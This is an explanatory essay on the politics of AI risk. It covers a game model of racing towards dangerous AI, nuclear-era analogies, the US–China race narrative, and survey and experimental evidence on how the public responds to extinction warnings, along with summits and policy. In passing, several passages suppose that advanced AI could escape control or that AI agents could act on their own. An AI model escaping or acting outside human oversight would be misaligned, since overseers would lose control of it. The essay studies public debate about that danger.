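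According to *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, the original version of the theory did not make clear which audience has to agree or how anyone could tell that it had. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, and Britain invaded. A leader may therefore need to persuade only the people who can authorise the measure, and when someone warns a president in private, that can be the president alone.

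Campaigners might hope to use this power against dangers that threaten everybody, but Wæver was wary of such uses. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, recall his criticism of scholars who wanted to treat poverty or the environment as security matters without asking how the "us-and-them" logic of security would affect those issues.

### Why shared dangers lose out

In his doctoral dissertation, summarized on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987-2023*, the international relations scholar Nathan Sears studied why governments so rarely take exceptional measures to protect humanity as a whole. Nobody has the authority to act for all of humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears argued that two accounts of a danger compete for their leaders' attention, one in which the danger threatens everyone and one in which a rival threatens the nation. When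 the second prevails, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger itself. Which one prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the interests and influence of the domestic groups that declare threats, and leaders' beliefs.

His first case was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto over punishing violations. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

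Sears also examined the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. The convention fits his argument less well, because the great powers did sign it, even if the Soviet government then cheated. He also has only three cases, and it is easier to say which account prevailed once the outcome is known. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that existing explanations of such failures are ad hoc. They look instead at how people think about time, since anyone who warns of an existential threat implies that humanity's time may run out.

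Sears wanted governments to put humanity's survival at the centre of security policy. Hobson and Corry worry that powerful states would decide what humanity needs and pursue their own interests in its name. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, supports Sears's aim but concludes that it will succeed only if states see humanity's survival as part of their own national security. States have some reason to see it that way, since a state that caused a global catastrophe would also ruin itself. Whether this is enough to sway them depends on how strongly they fear such a catastrophe compared with losing to a rival.

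### Two fears in one game

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two fears can have opposite effects. Two states each choose whether to race towards a dangerous technology or go slow. A state that races alone gains 3, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a probability of zero if both go slow, 5% if one races and 10% if both do.

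If the rival goes slow, racing yields 3 − 5 = −2 on average and going slow yields 0, so going slow is better. If the rival races, racing yields −10 and going slow yields −10 − 5 = −15, so racing is better. Each state does best by copying the other, so its decision depends on whether it trusts the other to go slow. With these numbers, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 29% likely to race.

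The table shows what happens when the fears or the prize change. Each cell gives two results, the first for racing and the second for going slow.

| Version | If the rival goes slow | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −2 or 0 | −10 or −15 | Copy the rival |
| Catastrophe costs 250 | −9.5 or 0 | −25 or −22.5 | Always go slow |
| Prize is 6 | 1 or 0 | −10 or −15 | Always race |
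| Catastrophe costs 250, losing costs 20 | −9.5 or 0 | −25 or −32.5 | Copy the rival |

More fear of the catastrophe makes going slow the better choice whatever the rival does. A bigger prize makes racing the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states end up at −10 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes a similar picture to people who favour racing, then argues against it.

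The last row is awkward for campaigners. Someone who warns that machines will soon be far more capable than people is saying both that the machines might escape control and that whoever owns them might dominate everyone else. If the audience takes in both points, the fear of being dominated can cancel the restraining effect of the fear of losing control.

The model leaves out that real states choose repeatedly, watch each other and change course, and that each contains companies and agencies with their own aims. Its numbers also depend on guesses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its own model counts defeat by a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe, though most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. The example here assumes defeat is a tenth as bad, but nobody knows the right ratio.

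The most important assumption is that a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe were 10% whether one state raced or both did. A state whose rival was racing would then face the same risk whatever it did, so it should race however terrible the catastrophe might be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the race. It suggests sharing the prize as a remedy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds instead that pausing serves each state's own interest once the potential losses are large enough. Modellers can get either answer, depending on how much they think one state's restraint reduces the danger to itself.

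### The letter and the missile gap

In their 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, Einstein and Szilard warned about Germany as well as the atomic bomb. Szilard feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and the letter ended with two signs that it might be trying to: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and scientists in Berlin were repeating American uranium experiments.

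The warning helped to start a weapons programme, though more slowly than people often suppose. Roosevelt's uranium committee began with $6,000 for experiments. A 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was feasible probably did more than the warning to bring about the Manhattan Project, the full-scale American effort that began the following year.

Germany turned out to be hardly racing. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and in late 1944 American investigators found evidence that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

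He could not have known that in 1939. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster, so Szilard had reason to want an American programme even if he thought that unlikely. But precautions against one rival can alert another. Physicists in the West had stopped publishing their work on fission to keep it from Germany. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed the silence in the journals, guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Stalin learned much more about the Western work from spies.

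The "missile gap" was a more public scare. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could carry a warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights that he did not want to reveal.

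By September 1961, American analysts had used pictures from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still built about a thousand intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Fear of an imaginary gap was one of several causes of this build-up, since the armed forces and manufacturers wanted the missiles anyway.

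These two cases show that fear of a rival can persist after the evidence for it has gone, because by then a programme has staff, money and momentum. It doesn't follow that such fear is usually mistaken. Germany was rearming in the 1930s, and British fear of its bombers produced the radar stations and fighters that Britain needed in 1940.

### The race with China

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were among the first to distinguish the danger of an AI race from the danger of talking about one. They argued that either the race or the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and could make conflict more likely. They also suggested describing AI in ways that would foster cooperation.

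Talk of an AI race spread anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. The same year, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both American parties came to agree that regulation must not hold the country back in its competition with China.

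It is much less clear that China is racing towards the same goal. Transformer reports that the government's main plan for AI focuses on spreading it through industry and does not mention AGI, and that the state has made no concerted effort to pool computing power. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Beijing's deliberations are closed, so outsiders have to infer its aims from public documents. Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so the publication has its own point of view.

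A mistaken belief in a race can still start one. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. American campaigners most need those people to succeed.

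Satellites eventually settled the argument about missiles, but they cannot show what an AI system is able to do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of it are often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They also note that leaders who regard superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to prevent it. A leader who became convinced that a rival was about to achieve it might bomb the rival's data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war.

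### Worried about AI, and in favour of military AI

If fear of AI simply made people want less of it, those who see the most danger would be the least willing to let armies use it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) expected to find this in the survey they report in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they agreed that AI threatens jobs, people's control over their lives, fair elections and humanity's existence.

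People who saw more risk were more supportive of military AI. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, after allowing for other attitudes, age, sex and education. This was much less than the 0.45 points for perceived benefits. The link with risk held even for the autonomous system, which was the least popular of the six uses in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that this may result from a "security dilemma", in which each side arms to feel safer and so makes the other feel less safe. People who think AI is powerful and expect other countries to use it may want their own army to have it too. The researchers add that high risk scores may just reflect a belief that AI is important, and that a single survey can't distinguish between the explanations.

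Another result from the survey counts against the security dilemma. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were also more supportive of military AI, by the same 0.10 points, even though trusting those rules should make them feel less need to arm. One possible explanation is that some people give high answers to most questions. The survey is good evidence that worrying about AI does not necessarily lead people to oppose its military use, but weak evidence that worry causes them to support it.

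### The argument against slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and several rival chief executives agreed. President Trump refused. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he said "Whoever wins AI wins," was worried about giving up America's lead over China, and thought that winning would help deal with the risks.

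Trump also denied that there was much to fear. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying that robots would not take over the world. In the model, this sets the harm from catastrophe at zero, which makes racing the better choice whatever China does. His conclusion follows from his premises. Evidence that China is not racing would not overturn it, so a critic would first have to persuade him that the danger is real.

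For people who do accept the danger, the competition argument is strong against slowing down alone, which is the worst result in the original model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies worried about their own models to slow down without asking permission. But a company that did so would be slowing down alone, which is why Amodei had said that one company's restraint would not be enough. The argument is weaker against slowing down together. Amodei had asked for common standards among democracies and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

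The claim that winning would make AI safer is even weaker. The leader gains time for safety work only if it is willing to give up some of its lead, and a government afraid of being overtaken won't want to. It also wouldn't matter much who had won if the winner then lost control of the system.

Their own industry's earlier warnings were one of the obstacles the executives faced. Amodei had said that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Altman, who now agreed with Amodei, had told the Senate in May 2025 that he wanted regulation "that does not slow us down".

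### When rivals fear the same loss

Fear of a shared catastrophe can also lead rivals to negotiate. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, the frightened superpowers had agreed on a direct communications link and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both sides could imagine a nuclear war just as well in 1946, when Baruch's talks failed. By 1963, however, both had the bomb, and the treaty banned only tests that each could detect from a distance, so neither had to take a risk before the other did.

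Campaigners in a democracy usually frighten only their own side, but in the model that can be enough to prevent a race. If one state rates the harm from catastrophe at 250 and the other still rates it at 100, the frightened state never races, and the other gains nothing by racing alone. But if the less frightened state also values the prize at 6, it races, and the frightened state ends up with a payoff of −22.5. One-sided alarm is therefore safest when the rival sees little to gain, or when the frightened side is far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken.

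The choice of comparison may affect which fear people feel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* warns that likening AI to a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison because its effects would spread through many systems in uncertain ways. Another advantage of this comparison is that nobody wins a nuclear winter, whereas people who plan a nuclear attack think it can be won.

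Rivals who share a fear may still agree on little. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, finds that such talk increasingly steers governments towards managing risks and stopping the technology's spread, and away from disarmament or bans. Competitors can discuss managing risks without giving up the competition. When Trump rejected a slowdown, he was preparing to host President Xi Jinping at the White House later that month, and AI was likely to be on the agenda.

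## How do people respond to warnings that AI could end humanity?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Soon afterwards, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how the news spread worldwide and suggests that many readers probably then asked a chatbot to draft an email.

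In a handful of experiments, researchers have tested how people respond to warnings that AI could end humanity. Most recorded what people thought within an hour of the warning, and very few tracked their behavior.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a claim that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

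Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that such warnings distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. All three included Americans, and the May experiment also included an equal number of Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

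People who read headlines about AI catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not rate it as less capable of present harm, and in February they rated it slightly more capable of that too. Participants in the June experiment thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

In the May experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as we would expect if the headlines had distracted them from those harms. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected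 to pass an uncorrected test by chance even if none were true, so this one result is weak evidence of distraction.

In the experiments, extinction warnings did not make people less worried about AI's other harms. But critics also mean that newspapers, funders and ministers have limited time for AI. During the pandemic, people kept worrying about the climate but paid it much less attention, and a questionnaire about how much each harm worries people would miss a similar shift. An extinction story could replace one about deepfakes on the front page without making readers any less worried about deepfakes.

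### Which dangers do people find compelling?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

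The authors work for the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, and the paper is openly a plan for mobilising the public. They also believe that the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious motive to make it look like a poor message. But their method forces a ranking, so some theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. There was also no control group, and nobody had to sign or send anything. The test is decent evidence that Americans find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction. The paper concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme", but the test can't show that extinction messages fail, let alone backfire.

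The winning theme, jobs, does not necessarily lead people to act either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues say messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These are reasonable guesses, but the message test did not examine any of them. They also say the film *The Day After* mobilised the public, and suggest that it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War. The surveys from 1983 give that claim little support.

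A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, the group behind the Just Stop Oil surveys, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores presumably compare the harms with one another, so 14 would not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which harm prompted them to sign.

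Extinction ranked last in both the American and British tests, and because they used different methods, the shared result is stronger evidence than either test alone. The rest of the ranking is less certain because the American test had no environmental theme and the British test did not cover children's use of AI companions, so the best message depended partly on which themes the researchers included.

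The forum post finds the same pattern in behaviour. About 300 people attended PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes only a minute. The town's residents were also trying to influence a local planning decision, while the London marchers wanted the world's most powerful governments to agree on a pause. People may well have stayed at home because they doubted that a march would help, not because the danger didn't worry them.

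Leading with nearer harms risks a repeat of 1963, when governments dealt with nuclear fallout but left the arms race alone. Blocking a data centre in one town, for example, does not make any AI system safer. The post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a counterexample, since it owed much to the death of one teenager, Molly Russell, and now covers a far wider range of harms. The example is fair, but the act still deals with what people encounter online. Going from concern about a chatbot that upsets children to limits on how companies train their most powerful models would be a bigger step.

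Warnings about extinction may also be less effective because they are poorly communicated. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which stories with an identifiable victim made people more concerned, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

### An hour at Harvard

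On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard lecture hall to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. He spoke for 13 minutes, and the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for another 35. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%.

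The apparent size of that change partly reflects the form of the question. People chose between seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", whose midpoints are 50% and 70%. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so the answers are not forecasts of what will actually happen.

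These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate in the first survey was 50%, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave 5%. Their answers can show how people already interested in the subject respond to an hour of argument, but not how voters who would never attend would respond. Another forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were unimpressed, the real shift was smaller.

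The lack of a control group matters less than usual for ruling out outside events, because news is unlikely to have changed 29 minds during a one-hour event. Something about the evening probably did. The survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of a sympathetic audience, or of thinking about doom for an hour.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them. Two people are too few to show a trend, but the newcomers' responses suggest that an explanation can persuade people who have not already made up their minds.

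Neither Kestin and Soares nor Hoes and Gilardi reported surveying their participants again weeks later. Work on other subjects suggests that they would have found much smaller effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured how far conversations changed people's views, both immediately and at a later follow-up. The effect of talking to an AI system fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of talking to a skilled human fell from 7.3 to 0.4. If the Harvard shift faded as fast as the human persuaders' effect, about a third of a point would remain. People who attend a lecture and perhaps read the book may retain more of the shift, but only a second survey could show whether they do. Such surveys are cheap. Social Change Lab's funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants.

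In November 2026 MIRI ran an advertisement about the danger, and critics complained that it stated the threat without explaining it. The experiments partly support them. Five headlines shifted beliefs a little in 2024, so a short warning can have some effect, but the Harvard newcomers heard reasons, objections and replies. Witte's model predicts denial when someone learns from an advertisement that AI may kill her but gets neither a reason nor anything to do about it. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the same response to the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They think its boldness gets attention, but that most people then dismiss it. An advertisement can still be worth running if it leads people to a longer explanation, and MIRI could check that by counting how many went on to read one.

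### The polls before and after September

National polls can show whether opinion moved, but they can't isolate the effect of one warning. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity. A smaller survey in late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, used almost the same wording. Yahoo News and YouGov asked in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity. A Politico poll, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed the warnings of September 2026.

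| Date | What the figure counts | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| Late 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | Think it likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
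| September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The questions behind the last four rows differ too much for the rising figures to show a trend. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% can be concerned about it without thinking it likely. The wording behind the 73%, "could potentially threaten", is also a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". The first two rows are the most comparable pair, and they show concern falling by ten points in the year and a half after the prominent warnings of 2023.

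Wording may also explain why two sources disagree about whether fear of losing control of AI has fallen. The forum post cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that concern has held steady at around 60%.

The Quinnipiac University Poll provides the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of opinion around the September warnings. At the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as at the end of March. So three weeks of alarming news did not visibly make people more negative about AI in general. But the question was about daily life, and a person can fear extinction while finding a chatbot useful. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the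 week of the warnings.

The September polls are more consistent on what people want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% thought American companies should slow down, and another 30% thought they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the danger Coxon and Hubinger had been warning about.

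### Worried, but about other things first

All these pollsters brought up AI themselves. When Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These figures show that three years of warnings from famous scientists had not raised the issue's salience much, but they predate September 2026 and can't show whether it has risen since.

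In the October 2025 poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful, while the same public thinks AI may destroy humanity. These views are compatible, just as people can drive to work while worrying about the climate, although SmarterArticles finds the combination strange. People seem to know that giving up chatbots would not make anyone safer from superintelligence.

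Even when AI is on voters' minds, it may not change their votes. They have to weigh it against prices, immigration and other issues, and they need candidates who differ on it. To show that fear of AI moved votes in the November 2026 midterms, a pollster would have to ask people what decided their choice without mentioning AI first, because high levels of concern in September don't show what decided their votes.

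An issue that voters give little weight can quickly become important to them, though. In a discussion published by The Argument, one speaker recalled that polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Another feared that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way.

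### Liberals have moved and conservatives have not

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives, a difference that the national averages don't show. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

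Researchers who looked for a political divide over AI before 2026 mostly did not find one. *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025), by Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues, reports that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than climate science but were less politically divided over it. In an American study from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to try to explain why AI had not become strongly polarising.

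None of these studies was mainly about extinction, so they could have missed an earlier partisan gap on that question. Before the September warnings, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The warnings probably widened this existing gap. Liberals may also be reacting to Donald Trump, who has championed the AI industry and called the warnings a hoax. Kahan and his co-authors would expect that reaction, since they think people's fears depend on their idea of a good society, but the YouGov figures alone can't confirm it.

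A partisan split like this may help to get a law passed, because Democratic politicians now have more worried supporters to please, but it may also make the law less likely to last. If one party passes a law alone, its opponents may win the next election, perhaps before the law has gained the committed defenders that Patashnik thinks it needs to last. American climate policy has changed with the party in power for two decades. The split would also make it harder for experts to work quietly with officials, since a Republican appointee may hesitate to take advice on a danger that has become a liberal cause.

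Support for particular measures is much less divided than fear of extinction. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. With support that high, neither party's voters can be mostly opposed. If one party's supporters made up 30% of adults and included everyone who did not back the requirement, 53% of that party's supporters would still favour it.

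Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar abroad. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, with no difference between left and right. Those who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. A campaigner who wants a law to outlast the next election might therefore do better to ask for safety standards, which both sides already like, than to try to make conservatives as frightened as liberals. But people often agree to a standard in a survey before anyone has told them its drawbacks.

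### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Some people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction out of self-interest, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and that appeals to investors. Undark asks "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical danger costs these companies far less than dealing with the harm they are causing now.

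If the warnings are meant to divert attention from present harms, the 2024 experiments suggest that they don't do so for individual readers, who stayed just as worried about those harms. The suspicion also fits some of the people who give warnings much better than others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that likened the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but so did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other researchers. Coxon gave up his job. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

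People outside the companies have interests too, even if they have no commercial stake in AI. Soares has a book to sell and an institute that depends on donors who share his fears. An academic who predicts doom gets more invitations than one who predicts a muddled outcome. These interests don't affect whether the danger is real.

Company leaders who warn about AI start with little public trust. Only 3% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some and 45% had none at all. Across the five countries Seismic surveyed, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. It is unclear how this distrust affects the way people respond to warnings. A distrustful listener might believe an executive who says he fears his own product, because it sounds like a confession, or might dismiss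 the warning as more marketing.

The little experimental evidence on messengers suggests that they matter less than the message. In an experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation and that it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But neither messenger had a commercial interest in AI, so the experiment did not test the suspicion about companies. Testing that would require giving people the same warning about extinction and varying whether it came from a chief executive, an employee who had just resigned or a professor.

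## What has public alarm about AI changed in policy?

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major company paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

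The letter's request was not met, but a month later a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the European Union's AI Act published a reply. They thought parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for a world summit. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The letter at most strengthened the act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, and the success of ChatGPT would probably have forced legislators to deal with such models anyway.

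### An extinction statement and a summit

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy for the heads of rival companies to sign. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement, so he may have had the idea already. But he quoted the statement in a speech that October, while telling the public not to lose sleep over the risk.

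The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting both China and the United States to sign was an achievement, but the declaration imposed no binding duties on the signatories.

The American government acted at the same time. In July 2023 seven companies made non-binding safety promises to the White House. The promises covered only future models more powerful than any then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. President Joe Biden followed with an executive order on 30 October. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model that could pose serious security risks, and to share their safety test results, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief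 of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

Within about seven months of the pause letter, alarm had helped produce a summit, a set of corporate promises and an American order with some legal force, but not the pause the signatories had requested.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four summits in the series, each with a different host.

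| Summit | Official name | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU acknowledged possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 signatories backed "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | About 90 countries and organisations backed wider access to AI and its benefits |

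The promises companies made in Seoul were the most specific. Each company was to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By late 2025 about a dozen companies had published plans for doing this, though each chose its own limits.

The Paris summit departed from the earlier agenda. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. J. D. Vance, the new American vice-president, told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain objected partly because the text did too little on national security, so its refusal does not show that it had stopped worrying about AI.

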